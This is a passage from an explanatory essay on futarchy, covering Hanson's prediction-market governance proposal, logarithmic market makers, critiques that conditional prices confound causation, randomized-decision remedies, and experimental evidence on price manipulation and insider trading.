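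Hanson therefore has the contracts pay in a "base asset" that is worth holding anyway, such as inflation-indexed government bonds or shares in a broad stock index fund. In his example W is 0.127, and the holder of each welfare contract exchanges it for 0.127 index fund shares. Our trader would deposit 620 shares, hope to end up with 650, and earn the stock market's return in the meantime. She can also sell her contracts early if the price moves in her favor. If the country keeps the tariff, she gets her shares back as soon as the decision is final, so only bets on the chosen policy stay open for long.

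Paying in shares distorts the price somewhat, because shares tend to be worth more when the country is doing well. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, W is 0.8 and a share is worth $150. In the other, W is 0.4 and a share is worth $50. The average of W is 0.6, but a contract paying W shares is worth $70 on average and a share is worth $100, so a trader who cares only about average dollars would pay 0.70 shares for the contract. Traders also discount assets that do well in good times, which pushes the price back down. For a trader whose wealth rises and falls with the index, and who values each dollar in inverse proportion to her wealth, the two effects cancel exactly and she would pay 0.60 shares. Real traders will be somewhere near that case, which is a reason to prefer index shares to bonds.

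### A market maker that always quotes a price

Every trade also needs someone on the other side. Hanson's *Issues In Information Market Design* describes a hypothetical case in which one person knows something about a question and everyone else knows that they know nothing. Nobody accepts her offers, so the price never reflects what she knows. A sponsor can solve this by paying for an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to trade and adjusts its price after each purchase.

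The best-known formula for one is Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. In the N market, let q₁ be the number of "pays $W if N" contracts that traders have bought from the program, and q₂ the number of "pays $(1 − W) if N" contracts. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, give the total that traders have paid as

C = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

and the current price of the first contract as

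p = e^(q₁/b) ÷ (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

The cost of a trade is the change in C. The sponsor chooses b, which controls how much money it takes to move the price.

If b = $100 and no contracts have been sold, the price starts at 0.50. A trader then buys 50 contracts that pay $W if N. They cost 100 × ln(e^0.5 + 1) − 100 × ln 2 = $28.09, or about 56 cents each, and the price rises to 0.62. If the country cuts the tariff and W is 0.70, the contracts pay $35 and she gains $6.91. If W is 0.50, they pay $25 and she loses $3.09. If the tariff stays, the program returns her money, because she paid in contracts worth $1 if N.

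The sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2, or $69.31, and the loss approaches that limit if traders push the price toward 1 and W turns out to be 1. For a market with m possible outcomes that starts with equal prices, the maximum is b × ln m. Losses are usually much smaller. If traders stop at 0.70 and W is 0.70, the sponsor collects $51.08, pays out $59.31 and loses $8.23. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, proves that the cost depends only on the first and last prices, however many people trade in between. The sponsor is in effect paying for the improvement in the forecast, and can expect to pay least by opening the market at its own best guess. A sponsor who runs separate markets for N and Q, each with b at $100, still risks only $69.31, because the trades in one of them will be void.

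He also proves that when someone bets on W given N, the logarithmic rule leaves the estimated chance of N unchanged, and that no other rule of this type does so when there are three or more possible outcomes. A steel expert with no opinion on whether the cut will pass can therefore bet on its results without changing the estimated chance that it passes.

Choosing b is harder, and Chen and Pennock call it "more art than science". With b at $100, buying one contract near 0.50 moves the price by a quarter of a cent, about eight times the gap that the realistic tariff cut would produce. With b at $10 million, moving the price from 0.50 to 0.62 costs $2.8 million, and the sponsor could lose up to $6.9 million. *Futarchy Details* proposes spending about a third of the value that proposals add on average. It would add extra money just before the price comparison so that people reveal what they know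 by then.

Chen and Pennock described the rule in 2010 as the standard market maker for prediction markets, and named Microsoft and Yahoo! among its users. Kalshi instead runs an order book, which matches traders with one another, according to *Ghost-Filled Orders* (2026). An order book can work for a busy election contract, but a market on a stadium licensing bill would probably need a sponsor to fund a market maker.

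### From a company to a country

Hanson sketches three uses, and expects each to follow successful trials of the one before. The first is dismissing a chief executive. He thinks boards wait too long to do this, partly because chief executives often choose their own directors. In his example, an imaginary company called OldTek changes its charter so that its stock trades in two markets, one conditional on the chief executive leaving by the end of the quarter and the other on his staying. If the price with a new chief executive passes the 90% test, the board has to dismiss him within the next quarter. A junior employee who knows how badly things are going can trade anonymously. The chief executive can trade too, but only under his own name and with his pay on public record, so that others can allow for his motives.

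This case avoids most of the difficulties above. The stock price is already the measure of success, it is available without a twenty-year wait for an agency to publish it, and a new chief executive can change a company's value by several percent.

In the second use, a central bank sets interest rates using three weekly markets, called "up", "down" and "same". Traders bet on Hanson's forty-quarter score for monetary policy, and the exchange cancels trades in the markets for the two options the bank does not choose. If the price in the "up" or "down" market stays above the price in the "same" market throughout the week, the bank moves the rate by one unit in that direction. The bank would also publish the data that officials now see privately.

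Monetary policy is a natural candidate for futarchy because economists largely agree on what it should achieve, but the weekly schedule makes price differences hard to distinguish from noise. One small change in rates has little effect on a ten-year score. If traders expect the bank to raise rates next week if it doesn't do so this week, the "up" and "same" prices differ only by the effect of a week's delay. Markets in a general rule for setting rates would be more likely to show a clear difference, and they would fit Hanson's advice to bundle small decisions.

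The third use is governing a nation. A standing market estimates W under the status quo, and each official proposal gets its own market. If the estimate for a proposal is clearly higher, the proposal becomes law at once.

### The specific proposal

Hanson combines his answers to thirty-three design issues into a more specific plan. The country keeps its existing laws and adds one basic rule to its constitution. A bill becomes law when prices in a valid market clearly imply that it would raise W and the second market, in W as defined a year later, does not veto it. Each bill names a short period in which traders can approve it, and states what people must do to comply, which older laws it replaces, and who will interpret it. Courts settle what remains unclear and strike down invalid bills, such as those that violate constitutional rights.

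Hanson's sample settings are deliberately cautious. Anyone can bet, and anyone can propose a bill for a fee of $100,000, which the government repays ten times over if the bill passes. For a bill to pass, the two prices must differ on average by at least twice the gap between bid and ask in each market, in each of two consecutive weeks. If bids and asks are one cent apart, the prices must differ by 2 cents, which corresponds to a law that raises GDP by nearly 7%. To pass a law that raises GDP by 0.1%, the gap between bid and ask would have to fall below about a sixtieth of a cent.

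Hanson expects the system to loosen its own rules. Suppose the basic rule requires a price difference to last a year. Under it, traders could approve a new rule that requires only a week, and later replace that with two weeks if a week proved too short. Proposal fees could fall in the same way, from $10 million to $10,000, if traders expected the additional proposals to do more good than harm. He argues that systems that start with different cautious rules might therefore end up with nearly the same ones. This can happen only if the first loosening is valuable enough to pass the strict test, but a change to how the country makes all its later laws has a better chance of passing than any single law.

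The fee exists because conditional prices leave out the cost of studying a bill, which people bear whether or not it passes. At the sample rates, a proposer breaks even with a one-in-ten chance of success, so traders might have to evaluate many proposals that are unlikely to pass. In *Futarchy Details*, Hanson prefers to auction a fixed number of proposal slots, perhaps one a day or one a week, and to pay successful proposers about a third of the market's estimate of their idea's value.

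In the same post, Hanson describes a problem he has not solved. Imagine an organisation that measures its success by the capital people invest in it, with $100 invested so far. Someone offers to put in one more dollar in return for 60% of the ownership. If nothing else changes, the total rises to $101, so traders should approve. A national W that counts each group's income separately would detect some transfers like this, but only between groups that legislators thought to list. Traders might reject the offer if they expected a series of such deals to deter investors, but Hanson isn't confident that they would. He considers having two levels of rules, with a deeper level that is harder to change and can forbid such proposals in advance, much as constitutions limit ordinary laws. He also considers keeping a single level and letting approved proposals restrict later ones, and says he isn't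 sure which structure is best.

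## Whether the price shows what a policy would cause

The price in the N market estimates E[W | N], the average of W in the cases where the country adopts the policy. A government needs to know how much adopting the policy would change W, which can be a very different number, because governments do not adopt policies at random. For example, people who arrive at hospital by ambulance are more likely to die that month than people who arrive by taxi. A conditional market on their deaths would correctly reflect this difference, but that would not mean that ambulances cause the deaths. Statisticians write E[W | do(N)] for the average W that would follow if someone imposed N regardless of the circumstances. The causal effect of choosing N over Q is E[W | do(N)] − E[W | do(Q)]. Critics of futarchy say that its markets estimate E[W | N] when the government needs E[W | do(N)].

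*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) gives an early general version of the objection, using an imaginary market on whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would make a North Korean nuclear attack more likely. The example has seven equally likely futures, and Kim Jong-un keeps power in four of them and loses it in three.

| | Clinton wins | Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kim keeps power | 2 futures, 1 attack | 2 futures, 1 attack |
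| Kim loses power | 1 future, no attack | 2 futures, no attack |

Everyone in the example knows that swapping the winner would change nothing else, so the chance of an attack is 2/7 whoever takes office. But an attack follows one of Clinton's three wins and one of Bush's four, so the market would put the chance of an attack at 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush wins. Voters who followed these prices would choose Bush, even though electing him would not make an attack less likely. The traders are pricing the bets correctly, because a bet on Clinton only counts in the futures where she wins, and Kim is more often in power in those.

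### A good dismissal that looks bad

In 2022 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, applied the objection to Hanson's favourite example, dismissing a chief executive. In Dynomight's scenario, everyone knows the chief executive is terrible. A billionaire has just bought the company, and there are rumours that he hates the chief executive and would wreck the company out of spite.

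Suppose the chance that the rumours are true is 20%. A spiteful owner would dismiss the chief executive 90% of the time, and an ordinary owner 10% of the time. Dismissal adds $5 to the share price in either case:

| | Chief executive stays | Chief executive goes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary owner | $100 | $105 |
| Spiteful owner | $60 | $65 |

Out of 100 such companies, 26 dismiss the chief executive, and 18 of those have a spiteful owner. Their shares average (18 × $65 + 8 × $105) ÷ 26 = $77. Only two of the other 74 companies have a spiteful owner, and shares in those 74 average $99. The conditional markets would therefore price shares $22 lower if the chief executive is dismissed, even though dismissal adds $5 a share.

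Betting on the share price two years after the decision rules out a falling price as the cause of the dismissal. But the owner's motive still affects both the dismissal and the later price, so the price does not show what the dismissal would cause.

The price misleads the owner under both causal and evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory holds that people should consider only what their choice brings about. Some philosophers would defend the conditional estimate using evidential decision theory, which holds that people should choose the option that would be the best news to learn they had chosen. But an ordinary owner already knows that he isn't spiteful, so dismissal gives him no evidence of spite, and he should compare $105 with $100. The $77 is useful to an outside investor who doesn't know the owner's motives.

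### Letting the market decide

The obvious remedy is to take the decision away from the owner. Anders_H proposed that the governing body commit absolutely to following the market, as futarchy's basic rule requires. If prices alone determine whether the chief executive is dismissed, his dismissal is not evidence of the owner's motives.

Dynomight replies that a dismissal would still reveal what other traders had learned, using an example with two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B is a trick coin that always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. A day before trading ends, someone will reveal which way coin B lands. When trading ends, the exchange flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other.

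Coin A is slightly better, but paying 90 cents for coin B is a good bet. If B turns out to be the tails version, its price collapses, the exchange flips A instead, and the buyer gets a refund. If B is the heads version, the buyer makes ten cents. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment, and traders bid coin B far above coin A, as Dynomight had predicted. After traders learned which version B was, the closing prices were correct.

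Dynomight then changed the rules so that the problem could last until the close. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market ends at once and a 1-in-30 chance that someone reveals the truth, so either is equally likely to come first. Over 200 runs, on average, the market ends first in 100. In those runs the exchange flips B because it has the higher price, and B lands heads 59 times. In the other 100 the truth comes out first, and the exchange flips B only in the 59 cases where it always lands heads. B therefore lands heads in 118 of its 159 flips, so a contract on it is worth 74 cents. Even if B had only a 45% chance of always landing heads, the same calculation gives 62 cents, and the exchange would flip B instead of the better coin if the market ended before the truth came out.

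Defenders of futarchy reply that a trader cannot rely on other people's knowledge when her own purchase decides which option is chosen. Suppose coin B trades at 59 cents and nobody will learn anything more. A trader who pays 61 cents, hoping that others know better, pushes B's price above A's, so the exchange flips B and she loses two cents on average. Inflated bids make sense only for people who expect new information before the market closes. Dynomight accepts that a trader who knows she is the last has a reason to bid honestly, but worries that everyone would then wait until the last second.

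Dynomight also claims to have proved that no change to the payouts can fix this. For example, two traders might each think there is an even chance that coin B's final price will be high enough for a flip, and that the coin would land heads 70% of the time in those cases. If the price is too low, one trader thinks the coin would land heads 40% of the time, and the other 10%. Their overall estimates are therefore 55% and 40%. But both get a refund when the coin isn't flipped, so their disagreement never affects their profits. They will pay the same price under any payout formula, and that price cannot reflect both of their beliefs.

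The proof is sound, but it requires traders to be unsure whether the final price will be high enough, and this uncertainty shrinks as the close approaches. It also requires the exchange to refund every bet when the price is too low. If the exchange sometimes flipped a low-priced coin anyway, the two traders could expect different profits.

### Hanson's remedies

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the coin prices are badly biased and that basing decisions on them would be a mistake. He calls the problem decision selection bias and says he discussed it in a talk as early as October 1999. He says it arises only when traders set a price, then new information appears, and then that information influences the decision. He thinks practical versions of futarchy can avoid this sequence in four ways.

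The first is to let people with access to the decision maker's information trade. If the billionaire's staff know about his grudge and trade on it, both share prices will reflect it before he acts, and traders will learn nothing new from the dismissal. This works if somebody who knows is willing to trade, but a spiteful owner who told nobody his plans would not trade on them himself.

The second is to announce the time of the decision just beforehand, so that traders at that point need not worry about later information. This deals with public news but not with secrets the decision maker already has. It also conflicts with Hanson's 90% test, which compares prices over the whole week before a decision, so traders on Monday have to consider what might happen by Sunday. This is a bigger problem for a bank bailout, where a week's news could easily transform the case, than for a steel tariff, where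 it seldom will.

For decisions with no fixed date, Hanson would hold a market just before each moment when a decision is possible, with waiting as one of the options. In the coin example, the options would be A, B and wait. If the truth about B were sure to come out before the later decision, waiting would be worth 0.59 × $1 + 0.41 × $0.60 = 84 cents, against 60 cents for A and 59 cents for B. The price of waiting would then include the value of learning more, which would no longer inflate the price of B.

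His remaining remedy is to make some decisions at random.

### A statue that signals good times

Early in 2026 a critic argued that futarchy would fail even if the market made every decision and nobody had private motives. The critic called futarchy "parasitic" on whatever it governs. Suppose someone proposes a giant bronze bull for Times Square that would cost half a billion dollars and slightly reduce national welfare. Each trader knows a little about the state of the economy. If traders believe that a country approves such extravagance only when it is doing well, they will take approval as a sign of a strong economy, and contracts that pay if the bull is approved will be worth more.

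Suppose W will be 0.70 in good times and 0.50 in bad, each equally likely, and the bull lowers it by 0.01. If the country approves the bull in 70% of good futures and 30% of bad ones, the averages are

approve: 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.50 − 0.01 = 0.63

reject: 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.56

and the bull goes up. The same reasoning could defeat a useful bailout, because approving it would suggest that a crisis was coming. Traders who priced the contracts by the bull's effect alone would lose money, so the superstition would persist. The critic concludes that traders get a convenient way to bet on the economy while the public pays for the statue.

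The arithmetic is right, but futarchy's own rule undermines the assumed 70% and 30%. If the approval price is clearly higher, the country builds the bull in good and bad times alike. Approval is then no evidence about the economy, and its price falls to 0.59. The rejection price could stay at 0.56 because everyone believes that a country without the bull must be in trouble, and no bet on rejection would ever settle and prove them wrong. A small trader who knows better gains nothing by buying rejection contracts, because the country still approves the bull and she gets her money back. But a rich trader could buy rejection contracts until their price passed 0.59, paying about 0.575 on average. The country would then reject the bull, and she would profit because the contracts would be worth 0.60 on average. She could fail if others took her buying as a sign of bad times and sold against her.

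The argument is more convincing when the two prices are already close and private knowledge about the economy determines which is higher. An active unconditional market in W would reduce the problem by making that knowledge public. The critic accepts that the bias shrinks when traders share the same information. "Parasitic" is also an odd word here, because traders' profits come from other traders and from the subsidy, whatever the statue costs.

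### Traders who gain from a worse choice

Traders can also distort the prices deliberately. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager choosing between two developers. The markets give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert thinks that A's chance is really 70% and that B's is right. If she trades on those beliefs, the manager hires B, the exchange cancels the bets on A, and she earns nothing. If she instead pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A and her bets on A stand.

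With the logarithmic market maker and b at $100, moving A from 60% to the correct 70% earns her an average of

100 × [0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.4)] = $2.16

and her false bets against B cost her nothing, because the exchange cancels them. The manager ends up with the worse developer, even though the expert didn't care who got the job. Another trader who knew B's true chance could profit by correcting the price, so the trick works best for whoever trades last or when few people are trading.

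The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm first formalised this problem in 2010. They showed that if the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule (a formula that pays people according to their forecast and the result) can make honesty the most profitable strategy for every trader. Chen and colleagues extended the result to any decision rule that sometimes gives an option no chance of being chosen. As in Dynomight's proof, the reason is that if the manager will certainly not hire B, an expert's pay cannot depend on her beliefs about B.

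They also proved the converse, that it is always possible to give experts an incentive to be honest if every option has some chance of being chosen. Each payment is divided by the probability of the option chosen. If the manager hires A with probability 2%, every gain and loss on A is multiplied by 50, so on average the expert earns as much as if the manager had hired both developers and scored both forecasts. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one exam question. If she might grade any question, and gives more weight to those she is less likely to pick, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

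Random flips also deal with the trick coin. If the exchange flips coin B 1% of the time even after learning that it always lands tails, and multiplies losses by 100 in those cases, nobody can bid 90 cents and count on a refund.

These guarantees apply to people who are indifferent to risk, consider each trade separately and have no other stake in the decision. Chen and colleagues expect such a market to pool everyone's information if what people know about one option tells them nothing about the others, but they leave open what happens otherwise. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026), a research plan for a system to help groups reason and decide, cites both sets of results and still describes making real decisions through markets as generally hard.

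### What a lottery costs

How the lottery works matters more than how often it is used. Suppose the billionaire's company decides 5% of cases by coin toss, and bets settle whether or not the coin made the decision. The apparent cost of dismissal falls only from $22 a share to $20, because most dismissals still come from a spiteful owner. The company would have to decide about three-quarters of its cases by coin toss before dismissal looked beneficial.

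Dynomight's version settles bets only when the decision is random. The company rolls a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the company decides however it likes, including by following the prices. If it lands on 20, a coin toss decides and the bets count. The owner's motives no longer matter, so shares are worth $97 if the chief executive leaves and $92 if he stays, and the markets show the correct $5 gain.

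In 2025 one defender of futarchy suggested that the share of decisions made at random could be as small as 0.1%. Bad random decisions would then be rare, but bets would also rarely count. The trader who bet $620 on the tariff cut would gain $30 on average if her bet counted, so with a 40% chance of a cut her expected gain was $12. Under the lottery, her bet counts only if the decision is random and the coin favours the cut, which has a 1 in 2,000 chance. Her expected gain falls to one and a half cents, less than the 60 cents of interest she would lose by tying up $620 for a week at 5%.

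To get her $12 back, the stakes would have to be 800 times larger. She would put up $496,000 and lose $56,000 if the lottery picked the cut and W came in at 0.55. The market maker would need b at $80,000 instead of $100, which would raise the sponsor's greatest possible loss from $69 to about $55,000. The sponsor would face that loss at most once in 1,000 decisions, an average of no more than $55 a decision, but it would need to have the full amount ready. Chen and colleagues prove that this worst-case loss grows without limit as the chance of any option approaches zero.

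An exchange could reduce idle money by running 1,000 decisions together and picking one by lot to be made at random. Since only that one would settle, the same reserve could cover every market, and a trader could back bets in all of them with a single deposit. She would still have to accept the larger loss if the draw went against her.

The random decisions cost far more than the subsidy. If a tariff cut is worth $30 billion a year, a 0.1% chance of deciding it by coin flip costs an average of $15 million a year, and a 5% chance costs $750 million. The lottery also gives every bill a chance of becoming law. At 0.1%, a bill that would otherwise fail has a one-in-2,000 chance, so paying Hanson's sample fee of $100,000 to propose it would be worthwhile if it would bring its backers more than $200 million. At 5%, the threshold is $4 million. A government could avoid this by using the lottery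 only to reject bills that had already passed the price test, but bets on adoption would then no longer settle at random.

### Choices that nobody can undo

When bets settle only on random decisions, hidden motives and late news no longer bias the price. The remaining objections concern money and commitment. Anyone with a stake in the real decision can then distort advisory prices cheaply. Suppose a government awards a contract at random 1% of the time and otherwise follows the prices 80% of the time. A firm that keeps its price above its only rival's wins the contract that way 79.2% of the time, but its bets settle only when it is picked at random, which happens 0.5% of the time. It could lose about 158 times the value of the contract whenever its bets settle and still break even on average. Honest traders could bet against it, but their bets would also settle only once in 200 times.

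The other surviving objection is that a government may refuse to go through with the lottery. In 2022 a play-money market put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and the implied chance if it did not was 5.4%. Dynomight pointed out that the gap might partly reflect what a declaration would reveal about how aggressive NATO's leaders were. A lottery could show whether it did, but Dynomight hoped that NATO would not hold one. If the whole gap were causal, a 5% lottery would add about a 1-in-320 chance of nuclear use, and a 0.1% lottery would add about 1 in 16,000. By contrast, if a lottery led a central bank to move interest rates the wrong way, the bank could reverse the move a week later.

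Chen and colleagues admit that a promise to take an action known to be bad may not be credible. If traders thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that NATO's leaders would follow the die roll, the stakes would have to be ten times larger to give the same incentive. If they thought there was no chance, larger stakes would not help.

Instead of a lottery, Chen and colleagues propose paying a single expert a share of the results and following the expert's advice. This gives the expert a reason to recommend the best option, but it loses the market's main advantage, which is combining what many people know.

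Another possibility is to use choices that are already close to random. Dynomight describes Hanson's suggestion of a market on the chance of war under each presidential candidate, with bets that count only if the vote is nearly tied. This avoids choosing a president at random, but the prices then reflect the risk of war under a president who barely won. If one candidate's narrow victory would set off riots that a clear victory would not, the market could make that candidate look more dangerous than he would usually be.

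## Manipulation, thin trading and inside information

Steel firms have a reason to bet against cutting the tariff even when they expect to lose money on the bets, because keeping the tariff may be worth more to them than the losses. Hanson expects people to attempt such manipulation, but argues that it would not make prices less accurate on average and could make them more accurate.

### Why a manipulator's losses might help

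Suppose W would average 0.64 after a cut, and the steel firms sell contracts that pay $W if N until the price falls to 0.61. Anyone who buys at 0.61 expects to make three cents a contract, and that buying pushes the price back up. Economists call traders like the steel firms noise traders, because they trade for reasons other than having information about the asset. Hanson groups manipulators with people who trade for fun or because they need cash. All of them lose money on average to traders who know more.

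Those losses also pay for research. Suppose an analyst could work out the tariff's real effect for $5,000. She wouldn't bother if she could earn only $1,000 by trading on what she learned. But if the steel firms' selling raised her likely profit to $10,000, she would do the work, and the price might end up more accurate than if nobody had tried to move it.

Other traders can offset the steel firms' manipulation on average without knowing its exact size. Suppose they expect the firms to push the price down by two cents, so they bid two cents higher. If the firms push it down by four, the price ends up two cents too low, and if they do nothing it ends up two cents too high. Over many bills these errors cancel out, leaving noise but no bias. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models this formally with a manipulator who wants the price to be near some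 target. When other traders are uncertain about the target, its average value doesn't affect prices, and more uncertainty about it can make prices more accurate by increasing the rewards for informed trading.

This argument assumes that informed traders together have enough money to outbid the manipulator, a reasonable guess about which way and how hard the manipulator is pushing, and enough time to respond before the decision. Steel firms are an easy case because everyone knows what they want. A bank's interest in a bailout might depend on loans that only the bank knows about.

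Traders also have to be able to find out the truth. If nobody can work out a tariff's effects over twenty years, the analyst has no useful research to buy with her $5,000, and traders may treat a large sale as a sign that someone knows something. Hanson accepts that prices respond to trades for this reason. He says speculators would let Bill Gates move a price somewhat because they would reasonably suspect he had relevant information.

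### What the experiments found

Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested price manipulation in a laboratory market in *Information aggregation and manipulation in an experimental market* (2006). Their asset had three possible values, and each trader was told one that was wrong. If the possible values were $0, $40 and $100 and the true one was $40, half the traders would know it wasn't $0 and the other half would know it wasn't $100. No trader knew the true value, but their combined information was enough to work it out. In some sessions the experimenters paid certain traders extra for a high price. Those traders bid too much, but the others would sell only at higher prices, and prices were as accurate as in the other sessions.

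That experiment suited Hanson's theory because the traders' information was enough to identify the true value. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, however, Deck, Lin and Porter (2013) report that well-funded manipulators who cared only about the price in laboratory markets could destroy its value as a forecast and mislead the people relying on it.

The largest field test is by Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* They used 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people trade in a platform currency that they could convert into charitable donations. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. They bought enough contracts to raise the price by five percentage points in one group, lowered it by five points in another, and left the third alone. This opened a gap of ten points between the first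 two groups, which closed slowly:

| Time after the trades | Gap between the raised and lowered groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Prices recovered faster in busier markets. In the week after the trade, they moved 33% of the way back in markets where the number of traders was above the median, and 17% in the rest. Where the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question, prices moved 47% of the way back, compared with 23% elsewhere, though that difference was only weakly significant. Without an outside forecast to check the price against, traders may assume that the manipulated price reflects somebody's knowledge.

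These markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and the researchers excluded any that would have cost more than about $2 to move, so nobody had much to gain by correcting the prices. The researchers repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, this time shifting prices by four points at an average cost of $15.72. The gap narrowed again, but prices in the raised group were still higher on every day recorded, up to six days later.

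Hanson can reply that his theory concerns traders who expect manipulation, and nobody in these markets did. Rasooly and Rozzi think their results understate the problem, because a real manipulator could trade repeatedly instead of once. By contrast, in an earlier experiment that Hanson cites as support, the economist Colin Camerer placed random bets on racehorses and cancelled them about twelve minutes later, and the odds had recovered within about twenty minutes. But bettors see many similar races, so they probably have a good idea of what the odds should be.

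Few bills are like horse races in this respect. If someone pushed the N price up by five cents and it recovered as slowly as prices on Manifold, it would still be almost four cents too high a week later, enough to pass a useless bill under a rule requiring a two-cent difference.

Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated a market with one rich, biased trader, known as a "whale", and 100 well-informed traders. The whale always valued the contract at about ten cents more than its true value, and it needed around 40% of all the money in the market to cause meaningful error. The price recovered more slowly when other traders were stubborn about updating their beliefs, and it could swing back and forth when they all copied the market price. The paper also derives a simple approximation for a market where nobody copies the price:

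price error = whale's share of the money × (whale's valuation − true value)

If a trader with 40% of the money has a ten-cent bias, the price is off by four cents. But a manipulator who doesn't mind losing money can trade as though W were certain to be 1. If the true value is 0.60, that is a bias of 40 cents, and a manipulator with 5% of the money can move the price by two cents. So the 40% figure is reassuring only about large traders who are mildly mistaken.

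A trader who places a very large bet is not necessarily a manipulator. Smart and colleagues mention a French trader whose $45 million bet on Trump in 2024 temporarily raised Trump's odds on Polymarket. The bet paid off when Trump won. Traders who saw the money arriving had to decide whether the bettor knew something, and they could not tell from the size of the bet.

Suspicion of manipulation can do harm even when nobody is manipulating the market. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports experiments in which managers could use market prices to make decisions. Managers underused the prices when there were manipulators in the market, and merely suspecting manipulation led them to choose worse policies. Futarchy's basic rule would prevent this by requiring officials to follow the price even if they distrusted it, but they would then also have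 to follow a price that someone had manipulated.

### When the price makes the law

A candidate who bets on himself to look like a winner gains some publicity and perhaps some donations, but a successful manipulator under futarchy gets a law passed. If a tariff is worth $1 billion a year to steel firms, they can afford to lose far more on bets than anyone would spend to move an election forecast.

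The refund rule makes this worse. Suppose W would average 0.64 with the cut and 0.60 without it, and a bill needs a two-cent difference to pass. That gap is far larger than a tariff cut could plausibly produce. The sponsor funds a market maker with b at $10 million. If no one else trades, the steel firms can push the N price from 0.64 to 0.61 for about $480,000. If the country cut the tariff anyway, they would lose about $19,000 on average. But if the push works, the bill fails and the exchange cancels every bet in the N market. The firms then get their $480,000 back and lose only the interest.

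Hanson's noise traders are useful because they lose money to better-informed traders. The steel firms lose money only if their manipulation fails. A small trader who correctly buys N contracts at 0.61 also just gets her money back, as with the bronze bull. A rich trader could return the price to 0.64 alone, so the bill would pass and she would make about $19,000 on average. People who want a bad bill to pass can do the same as the steel firms by selling Q contracts, which the exchange cancels if the bill passes. Deciding some cases by lottery would make some of these bets count, with the drawbacks described earlier.

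Hanson argues that a market that decides policy can't stay thin, with few traders and erratic prices. If it were thin, interested parties could get a favourable policy by spending very little, so they would start trading. If both sides had similar amounts of money, their trades would make the market busy. If one side had much more, speculators who knew this would make the market busy too, because they could profit easily by betting against that side.

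This is a good argument that people will trade, but trading doesn't guarantee that anyone knows what the policy would do. The argument is also stronger for some bills than for others. The steel firms would all watch the tariff market, while the car buyers on the other side would each gain too little to bother, so an accurate price would depend on speculators noticing any distortion and having the money to trade against it. A market on a minor licensing bill might attract only one interested firm.

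How long a market runs also matters. Polymarket's 2024 presidential market ran for ten months, and *Price as Focal Point* cites research showing that the effect of a given trade on the price fell more than tenfold as the election approached. If a market on a bill runs for only a few weeks, it might never get past the early period, when trades move the price most.

Hanson points out that if a market on a bill fails to attract traders, the country keeps its existing law. He concedes that a thin market could pass a bad bill by accident, and sees this as a reason to define "clearly" cautiously. But a cautious definition helps defenders of the status quo, who only have to keep the price gap below the threshold. Foreign governments might also trade at random to make the prices useless. Hanson replies that speculators who expected this would trade and research more, which should make the prices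 more accurate.

He is also open to limiting how much each person can stake. Smart and colleagues suggest considering similar limits for election markets, and note that PredictIt capped positions at $3,500, whereas Kalshi announced in 2024 that it could handle single trades of up to $100 million. A cap restricts a manipulator and a rich trader who would correct the price equally. Whether it is fair for wealth to buy influence over a price is a separate question. A cap would work better where many people know a little about a bill than where a few people know a lot.

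### When insiders trade

Companies and governments usually try to stop insider trading, but futarchy needs some insiders to trade. One of Hanson's answers to the problem of hidden motives was to let people bet if they had access to the decision maker's information. If a civil servant has read an unpublished study showing that the tariff cut would fail, her trades put that knowledge into the price.

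People who keep losing to insiders may stop trading, which leaves the market thinner. Betting can also reveal secrets that a government has good reason to keep, since a sudden rise in the price of a contract on an attack could warn the target. Some insiders also control the event they are betting on. In an interview with Hanson for the Cato Institute, the economist Ryan Bourne gave the example of markets on whether a politician will use a particular word in a speech. The speechwriter can win that bet by writing the word. A measure of national welfare is much harder for any one official to control, so this problem is worse for narrow contracts.

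Insider trading on war became a public issue in 2026, after traders placed well-timed bets before US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and again before the strikes on Iran. The bets were alleged to come from people who knew about the operations, but timing alone can't prove that. The American military build-up near Venezuela was public, and when thousands of people bet on when something will happen, some will bet just beforehand by chance. Proving insider trading takes evidence about a particular trader, such as access to the plans.

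If the allegations are true, they partly support Hanson's view of markets, because insiders' trades added their knowledge to prices. They also show why a government might not want insiders to trade. In both cases, the suspicion was that someone knew about a military operation in advance, not that anyone started one to win a bet.

### Causing harm to win a bet

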